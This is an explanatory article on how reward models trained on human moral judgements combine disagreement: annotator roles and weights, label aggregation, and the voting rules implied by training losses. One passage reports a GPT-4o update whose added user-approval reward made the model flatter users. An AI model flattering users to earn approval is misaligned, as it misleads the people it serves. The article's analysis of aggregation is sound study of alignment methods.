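# Weighting and aggregation rules in reward models trained on human moral judgements

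## How a reward model is trained on moral judgements

A reward model is a learned function that takes a question and a possible answer and returns a numerical score, which should be higher for answers that people would judge better. Developers fit the reward model to human judgements and then use its scores to train an AI system, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) described RLHF as the primary strategy by which leading AI companies made their language models more controllable and aligned them with human values.

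People mostly agree on many of the things they judge in this way, such as whether a sum is right or a summary is accurate. Moral questions are harder because people who understand the question still give opposite answers, and the reward model can give each response only one score. Someone therefore decides, deliberately or not, whose judgements count, how much each one counts and what rule combines them.

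An invented case will serve to follow the process through. A woman writes to a chatbot that her father has dementia and asks every evening where his wife is. His wife died two years ago. Should the daughter tell him the truth each time? Suppose the chatbot, which in its role as the system under training goes by the name of the policy, has produced three candidate answers:

- Answer A: tell him gently, every time, because he has a right to know.
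- Answer B: say that she is out and will be back later, because the truth makes him grieve afresh each evening and he will have forgotten it by morning.
- Answer C: ask him about her and look at photographs together, and tell him only if he asks outright whether she is dead.

The developer shows these answers to annotators, whose judgements become training data. It then combines those judgements, fits a reward model to the result and trains the policy to earn high scores from that model.

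### Verdicts, ratings and comparisons

Annotators can express a moral judgement as a verdict of right or wrong, a rating on a scale, say from 1 to 5, or a pairwise comparison that picks the better of two answers. Verdicts do not distinguish between two acceptable answers. Ratings depend on how people use the scale, so one person's 4 may be another's 3. Comparisons avoid this problem but do not record how strong a preference is, so an annotator who slightly prefers C to B and one who finds B appalling produce the same data.

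The ETHICS dataset, an early collection of moral judgements for machine learning, used two of these forms. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, gathered more than 130,000 examples from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. For everyday morality, a model had to judge whether the narrator of a short story had clearly done something wrong. For utilitarianism, the theory that well-being is what matters, workers ranked pairs of scenarios by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, and the researchers trained a model to give each scenario a score that reproduced the rankings. This second part contained the core of a reward model and used the same loss function that developers use today, although the workers judged pleasantness rather than right and wrong.

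Training on comparisons teaches a model to order the pairs it has seen, but does not guarantee sensible scores for other inputs. One model's scores were uneven. It gave "My cup is half full" a score of 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" −1.7, and it scored the death of everyone on Earth higher than a severe car accident.

ETHICS also shows that researchers can apply a rule for handling disagreement before training starts. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted clear-cut cases, so they had several workers relabel each example and discarded examples with low agreement. They took longer stories from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong, and kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. They also set aside about 1,000 contentious stories to test whether models could tell them from the clear ones. The three models they tested did poorly, scoring 56%, 58% and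 69% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart, also excludes examples on which evaluations split.

*MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) keeps items even when annotators' ratings vary widely. The dataset pairs 8,444 images with 21,977 written actions. Annotators answered the question "How morally acceptable is this action in this context?" on a scale from 1 to 5, and the target for each action is the mean of its ratings, normally three. The researchers report the spread separately (a standard deviation of 0.68 on average), but the target doesn't reflect it, so ratings of 1, 3 and 5 give the same target as three ratings of 3.

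MM-SCALE is a benchmark for testing models, not a training set for reward models, but it gives a useful measure of how far people agree about this kind of question. Park and colleagues held out one of three annotators and found that this person ordered pairs of actions for the same image as the other two did about 72% of the time. Agreement rose to 80% once they removed the actions with the most scattered ratings, so part of the shortfall comes from contested items. The six vision-language models they tested, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored between 53% and 62% on pairs whose mean ratings were at least a point apart.

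The annotators all spoke English and came from the United States or Britain. The annotation tool compared each rating with a model's prediction and asked the annotator to reconfirm when the two differed by a point or more. Annotators changed their rating in only 366 of 5,284 such cases, which is reassuring, but annotation software can still influence people's judgements.

### From comparisons to scores

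Most reward models learn from comparisons. Where annotators rank a longer list of answers, developers often break the ranking into pairs. To get from pairs to numbers they need an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It holds that the chance of an annotator preferring answer C to answer A depends only on the difference between their scores, r(C) − r(A):

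P(C preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(C) − r(A)))

The function on the right is the logistic function, written σ. If C scores 1 and A scores 0, the gap is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.731, so it predicts that 73% of annotators will choose C. The prediction is 50% for a gap of 0 and 88% for a gap of 2.

Training runs this backwards. The developer has the choices and wants the scores. For each comparison, the Bradley–Terry loss is

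loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

and training adjusts the reward model to make the total over all comparisons as small as possible. Suppose that 100 annotators compare C with A, and 73 choose C. If the reward model gives both answers the same score, the loss is 0.693 per comparison. With a gap of 1, the 73 who chose C contribute 0.313 each and the 27 who chose A contribute 1.313 each, for an average of 0.583. With a gap of 2 the average climbs back to 0.667, because the 27 now cost 2.127 each. The minimum lies where the predicted share equals the observed share, at a gap of almost exactly 1.

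Suppose the same annotators also compare the other two pairs, and 62 prefer A to B while 82 prefer C to B. Scores of 1 for C, 0 for A and −0.5 for B reproduce all three results to the nearest percentage point. A single set of scores rarely matches real data this closely, so the fit is usually a compromise.

Only the differences between scores for answers to the same question are meaningful. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a question changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. A score of 1 for answer C therefore does not mean that C is good in absolute terms, and it is not comparable to a score of 1 for an answer to another question.

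The reward model is a neural network, often a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, and it uses the same internal settings to score answers to every question. Training it on 100 people's judgements about a father with dementia will therefore also change its scores for answers about white lies to children or bad news in hospitals. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that applies the mathematics of voting to AI training, points out that the reward model has to generalise to answers, questions and people outside its training data.

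The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has one true score, which annotators report with some random error, and the same survey points out that this is an odd assumption for moral questions. It implies that the 27 people who chose A made a mistake. But they may believe that one should not lie to one's father or dodge his questions, and would say so again tomorrow. The loss is calculated the same way in both cases, so training resolves moral disagreements with a formula designed for measurement error. Under ideal conditions, this formula ranks answers as an old voting rule called the Borda count would.

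### From scores to behaviour

In the last stage the developer trains the policy to produce answers that score well. Maximising the score alone would go wrong. The reward model is only accurate for answers somewhat like those it was trained on, and a policy free to go anywhere tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting point:

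maximise: average score − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the policy and π₀ is the version it started from, usually the base model after some training on examples of good answers. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is zero when they are the same. The number β sets the price of moving. (Halpern and colleagues write the same objective with β upside down, so that a large β in their survey is a small one here.)

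This objective has an exact solution. The best policy takes the starting probability of each answer y, multiplies it by e^(r(y)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. For any two answers the rescaling cancels, which leaves

π(C) / π(A) = π₀(C) / π₀(A) × e^((r(C) − r(A)) / β)

The gap between the scores sits in an exponent, with β underneath it. Suppose that before this stage the chatbot gives answer A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time. With the scores from above, the best policy is then:

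| Price of drifting (β) | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 41% | 15% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 5% | 71% |
| 0.25 | 4% | under 1% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.01% | under 0.001% | 99.99% |

In the last row, the answer that 27% of annotators preferred to C has almost disappeared. Much smaller gaps can have the same effect. If annotators split 52.5 to 47.5, the scores differ by only 0.1, but with β at 0.02, two answers that started out equally likely end up at 99.3% and 0.7%. Real training only approaches this optimum, so these figures are limits, not forecasts. They still show why Halpern and colleagues warn that aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model can grow when a developer trains a policy against it. A slight change in who was asked, or in how their votes were combined, can reverse a near-even split and switch nearly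 all of the policy's answers to the other option.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not use a separate reward model. It rearranges the solution above so that the policy itself defines an answer's score, β × log(π/π₀), and then trains the policy on the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. DPO makes the same assumption about how people choose, so it treats disagreement in the same way.

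### Where weights and rules enter

Conitzer and colleagues ask which people judge the outputs, by what criteria, and how the developer combines their judgements. Six points in the training process determine the answers. At each point, a default applies unless the developer makes an explicit choice.

| Point of entry | What a developer can set | What happens by default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recruitment | The platform, the countries, the entry test | People outside the pool count for nothing |
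| Annotator weights | A multiplier for each person's or group's judgements | Each comparison counts once, so somebody who labels 500 pairs has ten times the influence of somebody who labels 50 |
| Label combination | A mean, a majority label, a soft label that keeps the split, or a filter that drops split items | Conflicting comparisons go into the loss side by side, and the fit settles between them |
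| Training loss | Bradley–Terry or another link between scores and choices | The usual loss brings its own voting rule with it |
| Welfare function | A formula for the social total, such as the sum of people's benefits or the benefit of the worst-off | One score stands for everybody, and nobody works out who gains or loses |
| Criterion weights | A multiplier for each separate score, such as harm or fairness | Annotators weigh the criteria in their own heads and report the result |

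Recruitment always involves some decision, because somebody has to hire the annotators. Conitzer and colleagues list Mechanical Turk, Upwork, Scale AI and Lionbridge among the services that earlier projects used, and argue that this step deserves more thought than it has had. A developer writes the training loss deliberately, in code, but may never have thought of it as a way of counting votes. Annotator weights and welfare functions are the easiest to leave out, because a standard training run works without anyone specifying them.

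### Human judgements and written principles in deployed systems

Increasingly, some of the judgements come from AI systems applying written principles rather than from people. In constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, a language model receives a question, two answers marked A and B, and some principles from a document called a constitution. Conitzer and colleagues explain that the developer records the probability the model gives to each letter and uses these probabilities as a training example for the reward model. The rest of the process is unchanged. The disagreement now arises earlier, when somebody has to write the principles and decide what to do if they conflict.

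Anthropic's documents show that it uses both sources. Its January 2026 announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, states that the company uses the constitution at various stages of training, and that Claude models use it to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. In experiments reported on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, researchers trained models on synthetic documents in line with the constitution, on example answers to difficult questions, and in a range of reinforcement learning tasks. All three kinds of training reduced misbehaviour in tests unlike the training data.

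People are still involved in the process, however. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, says that post-training aims at the values in the constitution and that the company engages crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), its European disclosure for the same model, lists the material for reinforcement learning as including preference data, synthetic data from language models, and chats on which users had given feedback, for instance with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

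OpenAI's most detailed account is older and concerns GPT-4o, so it is weaker evidence about the company's present models. In April 2025 OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described a process that starts from written principles, the Model Spec, and uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals to teach the model how to apply them. Later that week OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained why an update had made the model flatter its users. OpenAI trains on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety, fit with the Model Spec and whether users like the answer, and it wrote that the choice of signals and "their relative weighting" shape the model's behaviour. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting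 flattery, and it withdrew the update within days. Giving more weight to the approval of users who rated answers probably helped change how the model treated all users, though OpenAI did not isolate the effect of that change from the others.

In its explanation of the change, OpenAI did not publish the weights used before or after it. Anthropic's descriptions of its crowd workers and training data do not give the number of annotators, the countries they come from, the share of preference data that comes from people, or the rule for combining conflicting judgements. If 73 of 100 crowd workers preferred answer C, an outsider cannot tell from these descriptions whether the result went into training as 73 to 27, as a unanimous vote for C, or not at all.

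## Deciding whose judgements count, and for how much

When 73 of 100 annotators prefer answer C to answer A, how the developer should treat the other 27 depends on the annotators' role. If they were applying company policy, the 27 probably misread it, but if they were standing in for the public, the 27 dissenting judgements should count in the result. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely make this role explicit, and distinguishes three possibilities. Annotators can extend the designers' own views to cases the designers don't have time to judge, supply evidence, or hold authority as representatives of the wider population.

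### What the judgements are for

Annotators whose role is to extend the designers' views should answer as the designers would. The developer therefore recruits people who tend to agree with the designers, asks them which answer best fits company policy, and checks their work against the designers' own labels. The developer treats disagreement as noise, so a majority label is usually enough, and the designers can overrule any judgement they think is wrong. OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022 worked largely this way. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the system "to our preferences", and used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when hiring.

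When annotators supply evidence, the right way to choose them and combine their judgements depends on what the evidence is about. For a matter of fact, the developer wants people with relevant knowledge, and agreement among them is a good sign because they are all looking for the same answer. Condorcet's jury theorem then supports using the majority label. If each annotator is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time and a majority vote of eleven 92%. Annotators can also supply evidence about what a community believes, as in an opinion poll. The developer is then trying to measure how opinion is split, which requires a representative sample and a soft label, and low agreement is no reason to discard anyone.

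When annotators have authority, their judgements bind the developer even where it disagrees with them. Coyne thinks annotators can gain this authority only as a group, if the developer selects them at random or representatively and agrees to follow their decisions. The instructions should tell them what they are deciding, such as whether the system should be able to give a certain answer. Majority rule is the usual starting point for combining their votes, though Coyne allows extra weight for a minority group's votes.

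Coyne argues that people can have authority over a company even though it hires them and pays them by the hour, because governments also set up independent agencies and then keep their distance. The comparison holds only to the extent that the company is committed to keeping its distance too, and Coyne concedes that developers rarely give explicit consent.

The daughter's question about her father with dementia shows how much the choice of role matters:

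| Role of the annotators | Whom to recruit | What to ask | What 73 to 27 for C over A means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extending the designers' views | People who judge as the designers do | Which answer best fits our policy? | 27 people misapplied the policy, or the policy is unclear |
| Evidence about facts | Dementia nurses and experienced carers | Which answer will distress the father less? | Probably C |
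| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample | Which answer do you find more acceptable? | About 73% of the public favour C |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | Which answer should the chatbot give? | C, if the developer adopted majority rule beforehand |

Coyne advises developers to choose the role of people's judgements by looking at what standard settles the question. Judgements should serve as evidence where the facts or a community's opinions settle it. Where reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard decides between them, the developer should choose between extension and authority. The father's case contains both kinds of question. Nurses know better than most people whether he will have forgotten by morning, but their training does not settle whether a daughter may lie to spare him pain. In cases like this, Coyne would have the developer collect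 judgements on each part separately.

This advice depends on a view about ethics. Someone who believes there is a fact about whether the lie is wrong, and that some people see it better than others, can treat annotators as witnesses on the moral part too. Coyne acknowledges that the choice is "effectively a metaethical question". The arguments for choosing between extension and authority are more political. Extension keeps responsibility with the company, which also has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. Authority addresses the complaint that a handful of designers should not decide contested moral questions for everybody else.

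In practice, projects mix the roles, sometimes in ways that defeat their purpose. A developer that recruits a representative sample and then drops the people who disagree with its staff no longer has a representative sample. Coyne finds a milder case in Anthropic's early work on RLHF. The researchers let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter the workers by agreement. But they also discussed hard cases with the workers in a chat channel, which let the researchers' views influence the workers' judgements.

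### Equal weights and population weights

Once the role is clear, the developer can set annotator weights. In training, a weight multiplies the loss for each of a person's comparisons:

total loss = sum over all comparisons of w × loss

Giving every comparison the default weight of 1 favours whoever labels most. To count people equally, the developer divides the weight of each comparison by the number its annotator made. Each comparison then gets a weight of 1/500 if the annotator made 500 and 1/50 if they made 50, so each person's weights add up to 1. Equal weights per comparison can make sense for evidence about facts, where more work from a skilled annotator is welcome, but they make little sense if the annotators are meant to represent people.

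Population weights correct for a pool of annotators that doesn't match the population. Each annotator's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the annotators. If people over 55 are 20% of the annotators and 40% of the population, each annotator over 55 gets a weight of 40/20 = 2, and every other annotator gets 60/80 = 0.75.

Earlier, 62 of 100 annotators preferred answer A, telling the father the truth, to answer B, saying that his wife is out. Suppose that the older annotators mostly favour B:

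| Group | Annotators | Prefer A to B | Weight | Weighted votes for A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 55 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 55 and under | 80 | 60 | 0.75 | 45 |
| Total | 100 | 62 | | 49 |

The weighted total is still 100, but A now has 49 votes and loses. If the scores depend only on this pair, A's lead of 0.49 over B becomes a deficit of 0.04. With β at 0.1, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of A against B by 134 before the correction and by 0.67 after it.

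The correction makes the estimate less precise, because 20 people now carry 40% of the weight and a few unusual answers among them matter more. By survey statisticians' usual approximation, the weighted sample is only as precise as an unweighted one of 80. This calculation holds only if everyone labels the same number of pairs. If the older annotators produce only 10% of the comparisons, each of their comparisons needs a weight of 4.

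A developer also has to say which population it means: a country's adults, the chatbot's users, or the people its answers affect. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the population's answer as a weighted sum of its groups' answers, with each group's share of the population as its weight. This works only if every person belongs to exactly one group. Adding up results for older people and for Catholics, for example, would count older Catholics twice. The developer could divide the sample by both age and religion, but the resulting groups may contain too few people for a reliable estimate.

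A system can predict the overall figure correctly and still be wrong about every group. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group choose an option. A system that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second matches the overall figure of 50% but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

Weighting can't add the judgements of people who never took part. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, reports that about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, and that most annotation tasks are unusable on one. The father with dementia isn't on an annotation platform either, although the answer affects him most. The few annotators from a group may also differ from its other members. For example, older people who do paid online work may think about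 dementia differently from other older people.

### Reliability weights

A developer may want to give more weight to annotators who judge more carefully, but they are hard to identify when nobody knows the correct answers. A long-standing statistical approach estimates the answers and the annotators' reliability together. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to moral judgements, but it combines the judgements of language models, not of people.

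They took 42,501 dilemmas from Reddit, had GPT-4o mini summarise them, and asked several language models how acceptable the narrator's behaviour was. Each model gave a score from 0 to 1 under each of five moral theories, among them deontology, which judges actions by rules and duties, and utilitarianism. The method then works as follows:

1. Assume that each case is really either acceptable or unacceptable under the theory in question, and that each model's scores cluster around one average for acceptable cases and another for unacceptable ones. Every model starts with averages of 0.8 and 0.2 and the same spread.
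2. For each case, calculate the probability that it is acceptable, given all the models' scores and the current averages and spreads.
3. Recalculate each model's averages and spreads, counting each case in proportion to that probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The final probabilities are the consensus. A model has more influence if its scores clearly separate acceptable cases from unacceptable ones. GPT-3.5's scores averaged 0.55 for acceptable cases and 0.27 for unacceptable ones, while Llama 2 13B, a smaller open model from Meta, averaged 0.53 and 0.40. Given the published averages and spreads, a score of 0.6 from GPT-3.5 moves even odds to about 8 to 1 in favour of "acceptable". The same score from Llama 2 moves them only to about 2.3 to 1.

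Yuan and colleagues compared reliability weighting with plain averaging by adding a fake fifth model that answered 0 or 1 at random. Under averaging, the fake model agreed with the consensus more closely than any real one did. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, it scored between 72 and 81 depending on the moral theory, while the real models ranged from 34 to 75. Under reliability weighting, the fake model's score fell to between 42 and 56, and the real models' scores changed by less than 0.1.

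Averaging failed because the real models mostly gave scores near the middle, which one extreme score could outweigh. If the fake annotator's score is 0, the four real models must average more than 0.625 to bring the overall mean above 0.5, and if it is 1, they must average less than 0.375 to bring the mean below 0.5. The random scores therefore decided most close cases. Averaging was easy to beat in this test because the fake annotator was both random and extreme. Taking the median would also have limited the damage.

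The researchers also ran a small check of the models' consensus against human verdicts on 400 cases. The two matched in 56% of cases for deontology and 61% for utilitarianism, and in 68% and 78% of the cases that people found clearest. A consensus that resists a random annotator can evidently still differ from the answer that people would give.

A deeper objection to using such weights for moral judgements is that they can treat different values as poor judgement, because the method rates annotators as reliable if the consensus predicts their answers. Munir and colleagues call this the "noisy sensor" fallacy, in which statistical models treat people as faulty instruments and pluralism as error.

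Yuan and colleagues published a case in which a man's fiancée left him while she was working abroad, and he no longer wanted to look after her cat. Ten annotators from Asia judged him in the wrong, ten from Europe judged him in the right, and the models' consensus agreed with the Asian group. If the consensus had been computed from people's judgements instead and had come out the same way, the method would have counted this case against the Europeans' reliability. The method uses one set of averages per annotator for all cases, so someone who often dissented over family duties would also lose influence on questions about honesty. If a group consistently took the opposite side, the formulas would come to count its approval as evidence that an action was wrong.

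Agreement can also come from pressure. Munir and colleagues describe workers, particularly in poorer countries, who suppress their own views and guess what the client wants because they might otherwise go unpaid. Reliability weights would give more influence to workers who do this.

Still, some annotators click at random, misunderstand the task or stop reading, and giving their answers full weight does not respect anyone's values. A developer can look for carelessness without measuring how often someone disagrees with the majority, by asking the same question twice, including questions about what the text says, or reading people's reasons. Munir and colleagues point to methods that use written explanations to tell real agreement from low-effort answers. An annotator who prefers answer B every time, and explains that the father should not have to grieve each evening, is a reliable source for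 that view even if 80% of the others reject it.

### What public participation exercises did

Several projects have asked members of the public how AI systems should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had 1,002 American adults propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. The researchers wanted the sample to represent the country's adults by age, gender, income and region. It could not account for race, which the survey company's tools did not cover, and it left out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI.

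Participants had equal votes, but the researchers sorted them into two opinion groups by their voting patterns and scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. They kept statements that scored about 0.72 or more. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. A statement with 98% support in the large group and 70% in the small one has 89% support overall, but it scores 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.69 and is dropped. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and is kept. The rule gives each group the same influence whatever its size, so each member of the smaller group has more influence than a member of the larger one.

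The researchers' choices also mattered. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, removed duplicates and proposals they judged irrelevant, and set the threshold so that the public's document would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They considered giving popular principles more weight in training but did not, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

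*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants chose would govern. Multiplying the two groups' support weakens the objection, but only for minorities that the sorting picks out. A religious minority of 3%, spread evenly across both groups, can barely change the level of support in either group.

PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models, leaves the weights to whoever uses it. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, encouraged them to raise controversial or value-laden subjects, and linked each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. In Britain and the United States, they aimed to match their samples to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, but the match was incomplete and they only partly corrected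 it. Each of these samples had 300 people, according to *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that uses the data. Elsewhere they set quotas so that no region would dominate. All the participants spoke English, and the dataset as a whole leans towards white, Western and educated people.

The two national samples make up 40% of the participants, though the two countries have only about 5% of the world's people. Under global population weights, each participant in those samples would count for about 0.13 and every other participant for about 1.6. These weights would correct the balance between countries but would not add anyone who speaks no English.

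OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes something closer to a consultation, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, ranked four possible answers to sensitive prompts. All participants had to be able to read English. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. That figure may overstate support for the Model Spec, because OpenAI had trained the reasoning model on data about human preferences. The average could also hide much lower agreement in some countries.

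OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. It describes no weighting by country or group. Its staff and a reasoning model turned the rankings and comments into proposed changes. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about public opinion, while OpenAI kept the authority to decide.

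OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* nevertheless describes such exercises as a way "to help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". Coyne warns against presenting annotators as decision-makers while the developer keeps the final say, because the annotators then appear responsible for results they never had the power to decide. OpenAI's report on the consultation largely avoids this by stating that OpenAI decided which changes to adopt through internal review.

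## Combining conflicting labels before and during training

After choosing the annotators and their weights, the developer still has conflicting judgements about the same answers. Take another invented case. A man writes that his sister's husband is having an affair, and asks whether he should tell her. The chatbot has three candidate answers:

- Answer A: tell her today.
- Answer B: give the husband a week to tell her himself, and tell her if he doesn't.
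- Answer C: urge the husband to tell her, but leave the decision to him.

Of 100 annotators, 55 think she should know as soon as possible and rank A over B over C. The other 45 think the husband should get the chance to confess and rank B over C over A. All 100 prefer B to C. Whether the reward model favours A or B depends on a step that a developer could easily mistake for data cleaning.

### Six ways to label a disputed item

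Suppose all 100 annotators have compared A with B. The developer can turn their judgements into training data in at least six ways:

| Method | What goes into training | What it discards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority label | "A is better" | The 45 dissenting judgements and the size of the majority |
| Mean rating | An average score for each answer | The spread of the ratings |
| Soft label | "A is better", with a weight of 0.55, and "B is better", with 0.45 | Who chose what, and how many people answered |
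| Every rating kept | 55 examples favouring A and 45 favouring B | Nothing yet |
| One rater at random | "A is better" with a chance of 55%, otherwise "B is better" | The other 99 judgements |
| Unanimous items only | Nothing | The whole item |

Soft labels and individual ratings produce the same fit if every comparison has the same number of judges. For example, if 55 people chose A and 45 chose B, their individual losses add up to 100 times the soft-label loss. The fits can differ when the number of judges varies. If 300 people judged one comparison and three judged another, keeping every rating gives the first comparison a hundred times the weight in the loss. Individual ratings also preserve the annotators' identities, which the developer needs to weight annotators differently.

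Picking one rater at random teaches the reward model roughly what soft labels would, because about 55% of the labels will favour the A-like answer over thousands of similar questions. A dataset with only one annotator per comparison works this way even if nobody chose the method.

Mean ratings reflect how much better people think one answer is than another, which comparisons don't record. Suppose 55 of 100 people rate answers A, B and C at 5, 4 and 3, and the other 45 rate them at 1, 5 and 4. B then averages 4.45 and A only 3.2. If both groups keep the same rankings but the 55 give 5, 2 and 1 and the 45 give 2, 4 and 3, A averages 3.65 and B 2.9. The drawback is that people use rating scales differently.

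Keeping only unanimous items is a stricter version of the filter that the ETHICS researchers used. It would leave the comparison of B with C and remove every comparison involving A. The reward model would still give A a score, based on what it had learned from other questions. The filter also depends heavily on the number of annotators. If 95% of people agree on an item, a panel of ten is unanimous only 60% of the time. With a panel of three, about 26% of items that split the population 55 to 45 would pass the filter and look uncontroversial.

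### Why raw labels rank answers by Borda score

Training on soft labels or individual ratings leaves the Bradley–Terry loss to settle the disagreement, and it does so by a definite rule. An answer's Borda score is the average share of people who prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. In the affair case:

| Answer | Share preferring it to A | To B | To C | Borda score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
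| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1 | 0.725 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.225 |

B comes first. The following proof, simplified from the one in Halpern and colleagues' survey, shows that a reward model trained on these labels must also rank B first. It assumes that the annotators compare every pair equally often and that the reward model is unrestricted, meaning that it can give each answer any score regardless of the others. Let P(y, z) be the share of people who prefer answer y to answer z.

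1. Take one pair and call the gap between the scores d = r(y) − r(z). The average loss is −P(y, z) log σ(d) − (1 − P(y, z)) log σ(−d). Its slope, the rate at which it changes as d grows, is σ(d) − P(y, z). This is the predicted share minus the observed share.
2. Raising r(y) widens the gap between y and every rival at once, so the slopes add up. At the minimum their sum must be zero. The predicted shares for y, added over all its rivals, therefore equal the observed shares, added over the same rivals. Divided by the number of rivals, the observed total is y's Borda score.
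3. Add ½ to both totals, as if y had also tied with itself. The predicted total is now f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all the answers z. This function f is the same for every answer, and it always rises as t rises. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in the second step to Ernst Zermelo, who published a method for scoring tournaments in 1929.

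For the affair case, the fitted scores are 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. The model predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A and 73% prefer A to C, but the actual figures are 45% and 55%. A's predicted share is 18 percentage points too low against B and 18 points too high against C, so its average is exactly right, as the second step requires. With β at 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of B against A by about 200, although most annotators would have chosen A over B.

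### Why majority labels give the Copeland rule

Suppose the developer replaces each set of judgements with its majority label before training. A beats B and C, and B beats C, but the data now record all three results as if they were unanimous. Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent projects use majority labels in this way and treat the lost information as noise.

A never loses, so raising its score always lowers the training loss, which therefore has no minimum. The usual solution is to penalise large scores, and the proof above still applies with this change. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) showed that a penalty on squared scores adds a term proportional to r(y) to the predicted total in the second step. That total still rises with r(y), so the reward model still ranks answers by their average win rate in the data. With majority labels, each contest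 counts as a complete win or a complete loss, so an answer's win rate is the share of its rivals that it beats. Ranking answers by this share is the Copeland rule. A beats two rivals, B one and C none, so A comes first.

Annotator weights affect the two methods very differently. If the judgements of the 45 are given a weight of 1.25, perhaps because their group is underrepresented, they count as 56.25 against 55, and both B and C now beat A. With majority labels, this changes the order from A, B, C to B, C, A. A weight of 1.2 would not change the majority labels, because 54 is still less than 55. With raw labels, the weight of 1.25 only moves B's Borda score from 0.725 to 0.753 and A's from 0.55 to 0.494, and the order stays the same.

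The Copeland result also assumes that each label reflects the majority view of the whole population, but the majority of a small panel often differs from it. In a panel of three people drawn at random from this population, the majority favours A over B only 57% of the time. If a new panel of three labels each of many similar questions, the win rates are 0.57 for A and 0.71 for B, so B still wins. A overtakes B only when the panels have at least 19 members. Taking the majority of three therefore moves a developer only slightly from Borda towards Copeland.

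### Why near-copies matter

Borda scores depend on which other answers are on the list. Suppose the chatbot produces eight more versions of answer B that differ only in wording, and people are indifferent between them. B's score is now an average over ten other answers: 0.45 against A, 1 against C and 0.5 against each of the eight copies, which comes to 0.545. A scores 0.55 against each of the other ten answers, so its average is still 0.55. A now ranks above B, although nobody's preferences have changed. The fitted gap goes from 0.53 in B's favour to 0.02 in A's.

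Adding copies of B makes it lose because its lead depends on C. Against C, B does 45 percentage points better than A does. Against any version of A or B, A does 5 points better than B, counting an answer's comparison with itself as a tie. B therefore leads only if C makes up more than a tenth of the list. C was one of three answers before the eight copies were added and is one of eleven afterwards. Eight copies of A would have had the same effect, while copies of C would have helped B. Someone who wanted A to win could therefore add paraphrases of B to the list.

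Halpern and colleagues point out that language models naturally produce near-copies, since they tend to express a few answers in many ways. The number of versions of each answer that annotators see depends on how the developer samples and filters the model's output. Majority labels avoid the problem in this example, because A beats every other answer however many copies there are.

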